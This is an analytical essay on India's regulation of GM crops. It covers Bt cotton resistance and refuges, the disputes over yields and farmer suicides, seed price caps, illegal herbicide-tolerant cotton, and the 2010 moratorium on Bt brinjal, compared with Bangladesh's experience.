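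If every field is Bt cotton, the rare insects that survive it can mate only with each other, and all their offspring are resistant. With a 20% refuge, about 10,000 ordinary moths emerge for each one that survives in the Bt fields. Almost every survivor then mates with an ordinary moth, and their offspring die on Bt cotton.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the refuge matters. It assumes that one gene copy in 200 is resistant at the start, that moths mate at random, that Bt cotton kills every caterpillar without two resistant copies, and that resistance does not otherwise harm the insect. The resistant version becomes the more common one after more than 50 generations with a 20% refuge, but after eight with a 2% refuge.

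India's farmers mostly ignored the refuge rule because each had little to gain from following it. Going by Kathage and Qaim's estimate of the yield gain, a farmer who sows a fifth of the field with ordinary cotton gives up about 4% of the harvest and still has to spray that part. The whole district shares the benefit of slower resistance, and one farmer's refuge barely affects how fast resistance develops.

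Researchers found resistance to Cry1Ac in bollworms collected in Gujarat in 2008, and by 2010 in Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh too. A cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, had gone on sale in 2006. Each toxin slows resistance to the other only while both work, and many bollworms could already survive one. By 2015 the two-toxin cotton was also failing widely.

Fabrick and colleagues compare this with the United States and China. Most growers in Arizona kept the required refuges from 1996 to 2005. The authorities later also released huge numbers of sterile moths, and in 2018 the government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton areas. China had no refuge rule, and resistance started to rise around 2008. Farmers then began sowing cheaper second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, which leaves about a quarter of the plants without the toxin. These plants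 acted as an unplanned refuge, and resistance fell.

The resistant insects in all three countries had mutations in the same genes, so Fabrick and colleagues blame management for India's worse result. The countries differed in more than their refuges, but evidence from another Indian pest supports their explanation. The American bollworm eats many crops besides cotton, so it had a natural refuge whether or not farmers planted one, and it had not developed resistance that mattered in the field.

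### Why farm surveys and national figures disagree

In 2020 K.R. Kranthi, a former director of India's Central Institute for Cotton Research, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argued in *Nature Plants* that Bt cotton had brought few lasting benefits. India's cotton yields jumped in 2003 and 2004. Yet Bt accounted for less than 5% of the crop in 2003, according to WashU's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* (2020). Stone's *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop* attributes the jump mainly to greater fertiliser use and secondly to new insecticides. Most farmers switched to Bt between 2005 and 2007, when yields rose only slightly.

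Qaim replied that graphs of national trends cannot show what caused the trends, and that farm data from the same years are more precise. He repeated this argument on the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours GM crops. Mayee, Choudhary and Suresh, of the South Asia Biotechnology Centre, called Kranthi and Stone's conclusions biased.

Kathage and Qaim can be right about the farms in their survey even if Kranthi and Stone are right that something else caused the jump in national yields. If Bt cotton raises yields by 24% where farmers sow it, and they sow it on 5% of the cotton land, the national average rises by about 1%. Official figures leave out illegal seed, but even if the true share was 15%, the national average would rise by less than 4%.

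Researchers disagree mainly about the years after that. With Bt on 90% of the land, a 24% gain on each farm should have raised the national average by about a fifth. Stone sees no such rise, and by his account yields did not improve in the 13 years before he wrote. Cultivation bias may have inflated the farm estimate. Sap-sucking insects, which Bt does not kill, also multiplied as farmers used more fertiliser, and may have lowered yields.

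Plewis's 2014 paper falls between the two. Using state figures up to 2011, he found that yields rose with Bt adoption in six of the nine main cotton states and fell in Punjab, while the results for the other two were unclear. Nationally, going from 10% to 20% adoption added about 22 kilograms a hectare, but going from 50% to 60% added less than six. He expected the best farmers to adopt first and gain most, and chose an equation in which the gains taper off, so the exact pattern depends partly on that choice.

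Kathage and Qaim's data also end in 2008, the year scientists collected the first resistant bollworms. Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, surveyed growers in Karnataka's Ballari district four times between 2012 and 2017, starting with a sample of 320 households. Yields ranged from 380 to 976 kilograms of unprocessed cotton an acre, and across the whole period he found no gain in yield or profit from planting more of a farm with Bt cotton. By then all the cotton in his survey was Bt, so he could compare only larger and smaller shares of it on farms that also grew other crops, and could not show what would have happened without the gene.

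It seems most likely that Bt cotton benefited many farmers for several years, and that much of the benefit then wore off. India's average yield was 505 kilograms of cotton fibre a hectare in 2017–18, according to *Evidence for population expansion of Cotton pink bollworm Pectinophora gossypiella*. Official estimates for the early 2020s are lower, at around 450, and in 2025 the government announced a five-year mission to raise cotton productivity.

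### Farmer suicides

Campaigners were linking GM cotton to farmer suicides before the crop went on sale, and in 2008 Britain's Prince Charles blamed the deaths partly on failed GM crops. The proposed explanation, that farmers borrowed to buy expensive seed and then lost the crop, is plausible. A terrible number of farmers, nearly 400,000, killed themselves between 1995 and 2018, according to *Cultivating distress* (Kannuri and Jadhav, 2021).

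But India has tens of millions of farmers, so the useful measure is the suicide rate. Plewis took police counts of suicides and raised them to match a national survey of deaths, since families often hide a suicide. He then divided by census estimates of the number of farmers. In The Conversation's *Hard evidence*, he reports that the rate in the nine cotton states was 31.7 per 100,000 in 2001, before Bt cotton, and 29.3 in 2011. The rate for men rose until 2005 and then fell while most cotton farmers were switching to Bt.

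In Maharashtra the men's rate peaked in 2005 and then declined, but in Punjab it fell until about 2005 and then rose. Plewis notes that cotton yields rose with Bt in Maharashtra and fell in Punjab. This would fit an economic cause, though two states are weak evidence.

Plewis's figures cover all farmers, and only 5% to 26% of them grew cotton, depending on the state. This seems to weaken his conclusion, though he thinks it strengthens it. If a tenth of farmers grew cotton and their suicide rate doubled from 30 to 60 per 100,000, the rate for all farmers would rise only from 30 to 33, which ordinary variation between years could hide. The data rule out a large national rise in deaths caused by Bt cotton, but not a smaller rise among cotton growers in particular places.

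The main study on the other side, by Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) and summarised by the campaign site GMWatch, compared yearly suicides in four states between 2001 and 2010 with the spread of Bt cotton. It found that the two rose together in rain-fed areas. State averages cannot show whether the people who died grew Bt cotton, or what else changed in those years.

The timing is also evidence against Bt cotton as the main cause of farmer suicides. Reports of these suicides in Andhra Pradesh go back to the mid-1980s, and the deaths had become persistent by the mid-1990s, according to *Generating toxic landscapes*. Kennedy and King (2014), in *The political economy of farmers' suicides in India*, found that the states with the highest rates had more farmers with debts, tiny holdings and a cash crop such as cotton. Gruère and Sengupta (2011), in *Bt Cotton and Farmer Suicides in India*, found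 no resurgence of suicides after 2002. They acknowledge that Bt cotton may have added to debt in certain districts and years, mostly because of the conditions in which farmers planted it. The evidence supports this weaker claim, which is a reason to control where a new seed is sold and to help farmers whose crop fails.

### Controlling the price of seed

Once a new seed is approved for sale, whether developing it is worthwhile for the company depends on the price. Mahyco-Monsanto first charged about 1,600 rupees for a 450-gram packet, most of which was a fee for the gene. *Are there benefits from the cultivation of Bt cotton* describes an early survey which found that Bt seed cost four times as much as seed of traditional varieties and that net profits from Bt cotton were lower.

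Regulation helped keep the price high. Ronald Herring, whom Thomas and De Tavernier cite, points out that Indian law did not allow patents on seeds. But the regulators generally refused hybrids that carried the pirated gene, which gave Mahyco-Monsanto an advantage in the legal market.

Andhra Pradesh complained to the national competition authority in 2006 and then capped the price of a packet of seed at 750 rupees. Other states followed. In December 2015 the central government took over price control, and the following March it capped two-toxin seed at 800 rupees a packet and cut the royalty by about 70%, to 49 rupees. It abolished the royalty in 2020.

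The government argued that small farmers needed affordable seed at one price across the country, and that the Bt gene was worth less once it no longer stopped the pink bollworm. Many Indian seed companies, which had been paying the royalty, agreed. Monsanto and other biotechnology companies answered that nobody would bring new traits to a country that could cut their income at will. In August 2016 Monsanto withdrew its application for a cotton that combined Bt with herbicide tolerance, citing another government proposal that would have made it share its technology with competitors.

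Farmers gained from the caps. Subramanian's inflation-adjusted figures show that seed costs fell from about 1,600 rupees an acre in 2002–2004 to 910 in 2006–2008. Ten years later, seed costs were still about 930 rupees an acre, although farmers were sowing roughly twice as much seed per acre.

The damage to innovation is harder to measure. India has approved no new GM cotton trait since 2006, but the moratorium on Bt brinjal and the long court cases would have discouraged companies even if royalties had been generous. Abolishing the royalty may also have removed a reason for companies to report resistance and promote refuges, because they no longer earn money from the gene every year.

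### Illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton

Farmers got the herbicide-tolerant cotton anyway. Plewis's 2019 paper mentions reports that they were planting illegal hybrids with both traits to save on weeding, which they would otherwise do by hand or pay others to do. Nobody knows exactly how much they grow, but a government panel estimated that it covered about 15% of the cotton area in four large cotton states in 2017. In 2021 a seed industry association put sales of the illegal seed at 7.5 million packets, up from 3 million a year earlier. The association's members were losing business to this seed, so they had a reason to overstate the problem, but the panel did not.

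In June 2019 Shetkari Sanghatana, a farmers' organisation in Maharashtra that favours open markets, announced that it would break the law. More than a thousand farmers gathered in the Akot area to watch members sow the banned seed, an offence that can bring up to five years in prison. The police opened cases against some of the farmers, but the planting continued. Twenty-one years earlier farmers in Karnataka had burned GM cotton, so officials may hear opposing views of the technology depending on which farmers they ask.

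Illegal seed also carries risks that legal seed does not. The buyer cannot tell which genes are in the packet or complain if the crop fails. Nobody has to provide refuge seed, and GEAC gets no data on where the crop is growing.

### Signs that control is failing

The simplest way for GEAC to detect missing refuges was to check the adoption figures, which required no farm visits. If farmers keep 20% of their cotton land as a refuge, Bt cotton can cover at most 80%. By 2012 it covered 93%, according to *Yield and Economic Performance of Organic and Conventional Cotton-Based Farming Systems*, so at most about a third of the required refuge could have existed.

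Changes in the seed market can be a sign of illegal planting. GEAC did not allow Bt cotton in the north until 2005, but Plewis found that Punjab's farmers began spending much more on seed and much less on insecticide in 2004. Private companies' hybrids rose from 11% to 51% of the state's cotton in a single year. These records do not prove that farmers had Bt seed early, but an inspector could have used them to decide where to take samples.

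Laboratory tests on insects give the earliest warning of resistance. In India, the first resistant sample came seven years before the widespread failure of two-toxin cotton. Testing helps only if a particular result obliges somebody to act. The required response could be to stop sales of single-toxin seed in the district, or to mix ordinary seed into every packet, which would create a refuge without relying on farmers to plant one.

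Insecticide spending can be a misleading measure of Bt cotton's success, even though the crop was supposed to reduce it. In Ballari, farmers spent less on pesticide in 2015–16 than two years earlier because pink bollworms were so numerous that many had given up spraying. The harvest fell to 380 kilograms an acre, the lowest in Subramanian's survey.

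## Testing safety and consulting the public: Bt brinjal

Brinjal is an everyday vegetable in India, whereas Indians eat cotton only as oil pressed from the seed. When Mahyco put cry1Ac, the gene used in the first Bt cotton, into brinjal, GEAC had to decide for the first time whether Indian farmers could grow a GM crop for food. The company started work in 2000, and GEAC cleared the crop nine years later. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings in seven cities before stopping it.

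### What the borer costs growers

The fruit and shoot borer is a moth that lives almost entirely on brinjal. Within about an hour of hatching, its caterpillar bores into a shoot or fruit and plugs the hole behind it. No spray can reach it after that, so farmers try to keep the whole plant coated in insecticide. A survey in Bangladesh recorded as many as 84 sprayings in a season of six or seven months, or one every two or three days. Nobody who sprays that often can keep to the recommended wait between spraying and selling, which is three to seven days for most of the chemicals. The Expert Committee (EC-II) (2009), a panel of 16 that reviewed the crop for GEAC, cited the Bangladeshi survey and estimated that Indian growers lose 60–70% of their yield to the borer even when they spray. Researchers had also found residues of monocrotophos, an insecticide the government does not permit on vegetables,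 in Indian brinjals.

A Bt plant makes the toxin in its shoots and fruit, at more than 80 times the concentration that stops nearly all young borers from growing. In trials at more than 50 sites between 2004 and 2008, borers damaged 8% of the fruit on Bt hybrids and 26% on the same hybrids without the gene. The Bt plants produced 71% more marketable fruit. The Indian Institute of Vegetable Research (IIVR), a government body that ran the largest trials, estimated that a farmer would gain 69,239 rupees a hectare, or about $1,500.

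Reduced fruit damage explains only part of the 71% increase. If borers spoil 26 fruits in every 100 on ordinary plants and 8 on Bt plants, the farmer can sell 92 fruits instead of 74, which is 24% more. The rest may come from healthier shoots that bear more fruit, or from the way the researchers ran the trials. In *Bt Brinjal*, a 2010 review of the environmental assessment, Andow argued that the committee had overestimated the yield benefit. The committee also carelessly gave the cost of spraying as 5,952 rupees an acre in one passage and 5,952 rupees a hectare in another, although a hectare is about two and a half acres.

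About 94% of the estimated gain came from selling more fruit, and the rest from saving on insecticide. This estimate holds only if the price stays the same. A price fall of about 40% would cancel the extra income from a 71% larger harvest and leave growers without the new seed worse off than before, though buyers would benefit. G.V. Ramanjaneyulu, who runs a sustainable farming centre in Hyderabad, told IndiaSpend in 2020 that price was a bigger problem for brinjal farmers than yield.

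### The safety dossier

Mahyco's argument for safety started with the protein, Cry1Ac. It kills caterpillars by dissolving in their alkaline gut and attaching to receptors that mammals lack. Its sequence resembles no known toxin or allergen, and simulated stomach fluid destroyed it within 30 seconds. A single dose of 4.3 grams per kilogram of body weight did not harm mice. Cooking would also destroy the protein, since testers could find none after a minute of frying or steaming or five minutes of roasting.

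The company then compared Bt and ordinary brinjal for protein, fats, vitamins, minerals and the plant's natural alkaloids. Regulators call two foods "substantially equivalent" if the comparison shows no important difference, and then concentrate on what the inserted gene has added. Finally, laboratories fed or applied Bt brinjal to animals.

| Test | Design | Laboratory | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
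| Toxicity of one dose, rats | 5 grams per kilogram of body weight | Intox, Pune | 2003 |
| Toxicity of repeated doses, rats | Five days a week for 90 days | Intox, Pune | 2005 |
| Allergy, rats | Immune reaction to a protein extract | Rallis, Bangalore | 2005 |
| Feeding, carp | Up to 45% brinjal in the feed | Central Institute of Fisheries Education | 2005 |
| Feeding, rabbits and goats | 90 days | Advinus Therapeutics, Bangalore | 2006 |
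| Feeding, chickens | Up to 10% dried brinjal for 42 days | Central Avian Research Institute | 2006 |
| Feeding, dairy cows | 42 days | G.B. Pant University | 2006 |

Ramesh was only partly right when he later wrote that the developers had done the tests themselves and that no independent laboratory had done any. Public institutes ran the fish, chicken and cow studies. But Mahyco commissioned the work and compiled the dossier, and private laboratories it had hired ran all the 90-day studies, on which the health argument mostly rested.

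To measure gene flow, Mahyco planted a square of Bt brinjal in 2002 surrounded by rings of ordinary brinjal, put beehives at the corners and tested the seed from the rings. Bt pollen had fertilised 1.5% to 2.7% of the seed, up to 20 metres away. IIVR scientists supervised a larger version in 2007 and 2008, with plots out to 300 metres, and found less than 1% crossing and none beyond 30 metres. IIVR also tried to cross brinjal with its wild relatives by hand, and only one, *Solanum incanum*, gave a worthwhile result. Laboratories tested purified toxin on bees, ladybirds and other useful insects without finding harm, and nobody detected the toxin in soil where the crop had grown.

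### What the committees of 2006 and 2009 concluded

GEAC posted a summary of the data in June 2006 and appointed a committee under Deepak Pental, the vice-chancellor of the University of Delhi and a developer of the GM mustard. The committee reported in July 2007. It accepted that Mahyco had followed the protocols and that the data showed the crop was safe. But it wanted to go step by step with India's first GM food crop, and asked for more studies to confirm the results and to show that Bt brinjal was better than other ways of controlling the borer.

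According to GMWatch's *Independent expert committee on Bt brinjal finalizes report* (2006), a group calling itself the Independent Expert Committee found that Mahyco had skipped some tests in DBT's guidelines and altered others, and that nobody could judge the toxicity results without the raw data.

In August 2007 GEAC allowed two seasons of large trials under IIVR's supervision and set 12 conditions. Mahyco and IIVR met most of them, including more frequent measurements of the toxin in the plant. They studied pollen at two sites instead of the six GEAC had asked for, because six would have needed 552 acres. The government's food technology institute declined to compare the flavour of Bt and ordinary fruit. GEAC dropped a test in which goats would have eaten the leaves. It had asked for it after reports that sheep had died from grazing on Bt cotton, but nobody had substantiated the reports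 and brinjal leaves aren't part of a goat's normal diet. It also dropped an allergy test on guinea pigs, which India's new food safety guidelines of 2008 no longer required.

GEAC also asked for a study of the crop's economic and social effects. The 2009 committee wrote that government economists had started one, but Governance Now's *Socio-economic impact study for Bt brinjal not done* (2010) reported that the ministry's own documents suggested nobody had done it. This was the most serious gap, because the 2006 committee had asked specifically for evidence that the crop was better than the alternatives.

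The 2009 committee met twice, in July and August. It concluded that Bt brinjal was safe for release, that its benefits "far outweigh" the risks and that no further studies were needed. It said long-term feeding studies should not be requested unless short ones had found harm. It added that raising the standard because of hypothetical worries would damage research, especially in public institutes. GEAC accepted the report, dated 8 October 2009, on 14 October.

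### Objections from outside reviewers

The most detailed attack came from Gilles-Eric Seralini, a biologist at the University of Caen. In *Effects on health and environment of transgenic (or GM) Bt brinjal*, a report that Greenpeace published on its website, Seralini (2009) went through the feeding studies and found many differences between animals on Bt and ordinary brinjal. Male goats on Bt brinjal ate less and gained less weight, rabbits had higher bilirubin (a sign of possible liver trouble), and cows gave 14% more milk. He concluded that nobody could call the crop safe.

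The committee replied that these differences were small, within the normal range and unconnected with any tissue damage. This answers most of the list well. A study that makes 60 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will find about three significant differences by chance. A real effect should normally get stronger with the dose, last until the end of the study or show up under the microscope, and the committee was right to look for those signs. Some of Seralini's points were wrong. He reported that rats on Bt brinjal had walked in circles, but the committee pointed out that one rat in the ordinary-brinjal group had done the same, and blamed an ear infection.

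The committee's defence has a weakness too, because it relied heavily on the lack of statistical significance, which means little when groups are small. If Bt brinjal made one rat in ten ill, a group of ten rats would contain no sick animal about 35% of the time. The committee was also quick to explain away the result that did reach significance. Carp on a diet with 45% Bt brinjal needed more feed for each gram they gained, and the committee suggested that someone had recorded the feed wrongly or that it had leached into the water.

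Seralini's main complaint was that 90 days is too short to detect chronic disease. The committee answered that digestion destroys the protein within seconds, that millions of people had eaten Bt maize and Bt potatoes without reported harm, and that Mahyco had met the international guidelines. It also argued that a rat aged 90 to 110 days is like a person of 21 to 25, but that comparison is about the rat's age, not how long it has eaten brinjal. Seralini called it "a scientific nonsense" to expect proof of chronic toxicity from three-month tests (*Prof. Seralini's answer to ECII Report submitted to GEAC on Bt brinjal*, 2010). Three years later, a journal retracted his own two-year study of rats fed GM maize because the groups were too small to support his conclusions. The retraction is a reason not to trust his reading of small differences, though it doesn't show that 90 days is long enough.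 In *Bt brinjal event EE1* (2011), the epidemiologist Lou Gallagher read Mahyco's data as showing signs of inflammation, reproductive disorders and liver damage, and her reading faces the same problem.

He also argued that Mahyco had tested the wrong protein on insects, because the gene in the brinjal joins part of a related gene to cry1Ac. The committee replied that the brinjal protein is identical to the one in the approved Bt cotton and 99.4% identical to natural Cry1Ac. It wrongly attributed the 0.6% difference to a single amino acid, when 0.6% of the protein's 1,178 amino acids is about seven. The dispute matters little for human health, because the animals in the feeding studies ate Bt fruit and so ate the protein the plant makes.

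The environmental objections were stronger. In *No proper testing for Bt brinjal gene flow*, Gurian-Sherman (2009) of the Union of Concerned Scientists in Washington criticised the committee for treating the distance pollen travels as a measure of harm. The harm depends on what the gene does once it reaches a wild plant. The committee replied that the gene would give wild relatives no advantage because caterpillars rarely attack them. Yet elsewhere in its report it listed three wild relatives among the borer's reported hosts. Those three had not crossed successfully with brinjal in IIVR's tests, so the contradiction may be harmless. It would matter if borers also attack *S. incanum*, the relative that did cross.

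David Andow, an insect ecologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the critics, told Ramesh before the decision that the report gave him reason to doubt whether the assessment was adequate, but not to conclude that it was mistaken.

### The campaign against the crop

Outside reviewers could do this work only because campaigners had forced the release of the data. Greenpeace asked DBT for the toxicity and allergy data under the Right to Information Act, a 2005 law that lets citizens demand government records. DBT refused, citing commercial confidentiality. In 2007 the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals under the Act, ordered DBT to release the data. In May that year the Supreme Court gave directions in one of the public interest cases on GM crops, and GEAC put the dossier on its website. Jack Heinemann, a geneticist in New Zealand, recalled in a letter on GMWatch that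 he was able to review it by August 2008.

The Coalition for a GM-Free India brought together farming, consumer and environmental groups. Kavitha Kuruganti, one of its leading figures, wrote to the 2009 committee while it was working and then sent Ramesh a long reply to its report. Her *Response to Expert Committee on Bt brinjal* discusses the committee itself, the safety tests, alternatives for pest control and the experience with Bt cotton. Material from other campaigners, who used the slogan "I am no lab rat", also reached the committee. An "Indian People's Tribunal", with speakers from Greenpeace, universities and a state government, rejected the crop, according to SLIC's *Indian People's Tribunal unanimously and vociferously rejects the entry of BT Brinjal*.

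Farmers' unions disagreed about Bt brinjal. The Karnataka movement that had burned cotton trials in 1998 opposed it. Shetkari Sanghatana, which later led the illegal sowing of herbicide-tolerant cotton, and the Bharat Krishak Samaj supported it because they thought farmers should have access to modern technology.

State governments gave the campaign most of its political weight. Kerala wanted a national moratorium on GM crops of at least 50 years. Orissa and Bihar said they did not support the crop, Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka wanted to wait for more tests, and West Bengal asked its own experts to review the report. These five states grew about 71% of India's brinjal. Tamil Nadu also opposed release, although its agricultural university had bred four Bt varieties.

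### The public meetings of January and February 2010

GEAC could have made the decision itself. BioSpectrum, a biotechnology trade magazine, argued that its approval of a farm crop was legally final, and the agriculture minister, Sharad Pawar, said the same in public. According to Down To Earth's *Supreme Court seeks details on steps to protect indigenous varieties*, Ramesh wrote to Pawar that such decisions had to be transparent. But according to the minutes of its 14 October meeting, GEAC itself wanted the government to take the final view because the decision had such important policy implications.

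Ramesh published the committee's report two days later, asked for written comments by the end of December and promised meetings around the country. The Centre for Environment Education, which his ministry supported, organised seven meetings between 13 January and 6 February. According to Rural 21, it advertised them in the local press beforehand. Ramesh said he chose Kolkata and Bhubaneswar because their states grow the most brinjal, Ahmedabad and Nagpur because they are in areas with long experience of Bt cotton, Chandigarh because it is close to the farmers of Punjab and Haryana, and Hyderabad and Bangalore because they have biotechnology laboratories.

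Almost 8,000 people came to the meetings, including farmers, scientists, doctors, students and housewives. Most of those who spoke were against the crop. In Kolkata, 41 of 56 speakers opposed it, according to the blog D-Sector. In Ahmedabad, BioSpectrum counted 18 of 28 farmers and 13 of 15 scientists against it, while 700 people who couldn't get in stood outside. *India divided over plans for GM aubergine*, by the BBC's Geeta Pandey, describes about 100 protesters beating drums at the last meeting, in Bangalore, some of them dressed as aubergines.

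These counts are poor evidence of what Indians thought, because attendees chose to come and opponents had organised for years. Supporters hardly took part, and the industry and members of GEAC, who knew the dossier best, did little to defend it. BioSpectrum's *Dark clouds gather over Bt brinjal* (2010) noted that the industry had kept quiet since October and that GEAC members gave only cryptic answers when the magazine asked for their views.

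The Punjab farming group Kheti Virasat Mission also objected that the single consultation meeting in Chandigarh represented eight northern states with about half of India's farming population, according to Scoop's *Make Bt Brinjal consultation more representative* (2010). Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, had no meeting of its own.

After the safety review was over, Ramesh used the meetings to ask only whether GEAC's recommendation should stand. He did not ask people to choose between options such as releasing the public universities' varieties before Mahyco's hybrids, or starting in one state. He also did not say beforehand how much weight public opinion would carry against scientific advice. He could have invited a few hundred randomly chosen people to hear both sides for several days and answer specific questions. Their answers would have represented the public better, and campaigners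 could not have filled the room. But this would have left out most of the 8,000 attendees, and fewer of them might have felt that the government had listened.

Ramesh used what he heard at the meetings, and his decision acknowledges that many farmers there praised Bt cotton while others doubted it. He put the states' letters, the scientists' opinions and a sample of the emails on the ministry's website, and promised video recordings of the meetings. Anyone who disagreed with him could check his evidence, which had not been possible when Bt cotton was approved in 2002.

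### The reasons for the moratorium

Ramesh announced the moratorium on 9 February 2010. His reasons, set out in a long note available as Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*, were disagreement among scientists, opposition from the states, unanswered questions from scientists and civil society, negative public feeling, the novelty of the crop and the lack of any urgent need for it. The moratorium would last until independent studies had shown, "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals", that the crop was safe for health and the environment in the long term.

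Health was his most persuasive point, and officials and scientists raised it as well as campaigners. The head of the Indian Council of Medical Research and the official in charge of drug safety both told him that someone independent should test for chronic toxicity. So did M.S. Swaminathan, the best-known scientist of India's Green Revolution, whose own foundation was working on GM crops. Swaminathan compared the study he wanted to the research that had linked smoking to lung cancer. Brinjal belongs to a plant family with natural toxins, and critics feared that genetic changes could raise their levels. Mahyco had compared alkaloids to check this and found little difference.

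Ramesh's environmental case relied partly on claims that went further than the evidence. He called brinjal "very largely" cross-pollinated, but the crop mostly fertilises itself. Earlier Indian researchers had reported crossing rates from 2% to 48%, and Mahyco's trials found less than 3%. He also wrote that brinjal undoubtedly originated in India, but the 2009 committee considered the question open and mentioned evidence for an African ancestor. His case for protecting brinjal's diversity didn't depend on where the crop originated. The national gene bank held 3,951 samples and had identified 134 districts rich in varieties. Farmers could lose many of those varieties if they all switched to a few Bt ones, as they had with cotton.

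He also worried about Monsanto, which owned 26% of Mahyco, and about control of the food supply. More biosafety tests could not settle these concerns. He suggested that if any Bt brinjal were released, the public institutes' varieties should come first, because farmers could save seed from them.

The Indian Council of Agricultural Research and DBT supported release, as did several leading biologists. M. Vijayan, the president of the Indian National Science Academy, suggested as a compromise that farmers grow the hybrids only in limited areas. Ramesh thought this would be too hard to police, and that labels would be impractical in India's vegetable markets. Given what had happened with Bt cotton, he was probably right. But he gave no thought to how he would police the moratorium. In 2019 farmers in Haryana were reportedly growing Bt brinjal from seed that may have come from Bangladesh.

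One of his reasons, that Bt brinjal would be the first GM vegetable in the world, was wrong. American farmers had grown Bt potatoes in the 1990s, as the 2009 committee had noted in its report.

### Whether anyone did the tests

Ramesh told GEAC to work out a new test protocol with Swaminathan and other scientists from both sides. In November 2010 he told Parliament that GEAC had examined the documents from the consultation. According to a later parliamentary reply, GEAC called scientists to a meeting on the crop's safety in April 2011. There is no sign that an independent long-term feeding study resulted, and the moratorium is still in force. GEAC has therefore learned little since 2010, and growers have borne the cost of the delay.

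Ramesh's terms made the moratorium hard to end. He set no deadline, assigned no laboratory to do the tests and set aside no money. He also required both the public and professionals to be satisfied, without saying how this would be judged. Campaigners had no reason to help finish the tests, because the moratorium already gave them what they wanted. Mahyco had little reason to pay for new studies that its critics might also reject. A better order would have specified the study (for example, a two-year rat trial with a group size fixed in advance), who would run it, and what result would lead to approval or refusal.

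Ramesh's concern about resistance turned out to be justified, at least for cotton, where the pink bollworm adapted. The cotton scientist K.R. Kranthi supported Bt brinjal but told Ramesh that Mahyco's plan for a 5% refuge rested on simplistic assumptions, and that resistance was a very serious concern with a pest that lives on one crop. It is still unknown whether the brinjal borer would have adapted too.

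### State consent to field trials

The states had no formal say over Bt brinjal in 2010, but Ramesh gave their letters great weight. In 2011 the environment ministry began requiring developers to get a "no objection" certificate from the state government before each field trial, so a state could block a trial that GEAC had approved.

Requiring a state's consent to field trials gives a say to the government whose farmers bear the loss if something goes wrong and whose officials have to inspect the plots. The state can also insist on sites or precautions that suit local farming. But it has to decide before the trial has produced its evidence. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka had objected to Bt brinjal because it had not been tested enough, and a state that refuses a trial for that reason prevents the testing that could answer its objection. States can also refuse for political reasons without giving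 scientific ones, and few have consented.

The same rule applied to the next Bt brinjal. In 2020 GEAC approved trials of two hybrids from the seed company Beejsheetal, which used a different Bt gene developed by a government institute. IndiaSpend listed eight states where the trials could take place between 2020 and 2023 if the state agriculture departments agreed. Kuruganti asked for the safety data under the Right to Information Act and was told, as Greenpeace had been, that release would harm commercial interests, even though disclosure had already been won for an earlier crop.

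The state consent rule does not explain why nobody has tested Mahyco's crop for chronic toxicity. A laboratory needs only enough fruit to feed some rats, and a small fenced plot in one willing state could supply it. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to studies of gene flow, resistance and yield, which need sites in several regions.

A less drastic rule would give states a fixed period to object, require them to publish their reasons, and let GEAC move the trial to another state with similar conditions. States would keep full control over commercial planting, where their interest is greatest.

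### Bt brinjal in Bangladesh

Bangladesh approved brinjal with the same inserted gene that India had put on hold. Mahyco had shared the gene with the Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute (BARI) in a US-funded project, and BARI bred it into nine local varieties. The government allowed limited cultivation of four of them on 30 October 2013, and 20 farmers got seedlings the next January. *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh* (Shelton, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports that 27,012 farmers were growing Bt brinjal by 2018, about 17% of the country's brinjal farmers. The varieties are not hybrids, so farmers can keep their seed, and public agencies supplied it free or cheaply. Monsanto's control of seed, one of the main fears in India, was therefore less of an issue.

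Shelton and colleagues, who include staff of BARI and the project's other partners, report a BARI survey in which 505 Bt growers earned $2,151 a hectare after costs, while 350 non-Bt growers earned $357. But the Bt growers may have been better farmers or had more help from officials.

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research body in Washington, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in the 2017–18 season. It took 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in the north-west and chose at random which half of the villages would grow Bt brinjal. The other half grew ISD-006, the ordinary variety from which BARI had made the Bt one, so the only planned difference was the gene. Haque and Saha (2020), in *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh*, give the main results:

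| Outcome | Bt brinjal compared with ordinary ISD-006 |
|---|---|
| Plants with borers | 2%, against 34% |
| Yield after losses | About 40% higher |
| Cost per hectare | About 11% lower |
| Cost per kilogram | 31% lower |
| Toxicity of the pesticides used | 41% lower |
| Revenue | 27% higher |

The yield gain is well below the 71% in India's trials, though still large. It is also a more credible guide to yields on ordinary farms, because farmers grew the crop in their own fields.

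The trial covered only one season and one variety, and a US agency that had backed the crop paid for it. Farmers knew which seed they had, so cultivation bias is possible, as in the studies of Bt cotton. Bangladeshi campaigners had earlier reported crop failures among the first 20 growers. That group is too small to outweigh a trial of 1,200, but the reports suggest that results vary with support and local conditions.

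Results were more mixed in Haque and Saha's own survey of 101 Bt growers in 20 districts. Three-quarters reported higher yields, but the others saw no increase because whiteflies and other insects had damaged the crop. About 58% still sprayed against these pests, and 59% thought higher production had lowered the price. Haque and Saha chose farmers in regular contact with government advisers, so other growers may have done worse.

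Refuges are again the weak point. Bangladesh requires a border of ordinary brinjal covering 5% of the crop, the proportion that Kranthi had criticised in India. Only 52% of the farmers in the survey planted any border, and 40% had received no training. Shelton and colleagues admit that a plant with two toxins would have been better from the start and recommend one for the future. If the borer becomes resistant in Bangladesh, the same gene will be much less useful in India because the moths can move between the two countries.

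The Bangladeshi evidence weighs heavily against Ramesh's claim that there was no urgency. Small farmers there with the same pest got more fruit for less money and sprayed pesticides that were less poisonous. Indian growers have gone without these gains since 2010. The gains in India might have been somewhat different, since Mahyco would have sold hybrids alongside the universities' varieties. Prices would also have fallen if most growers had adopted the crop.

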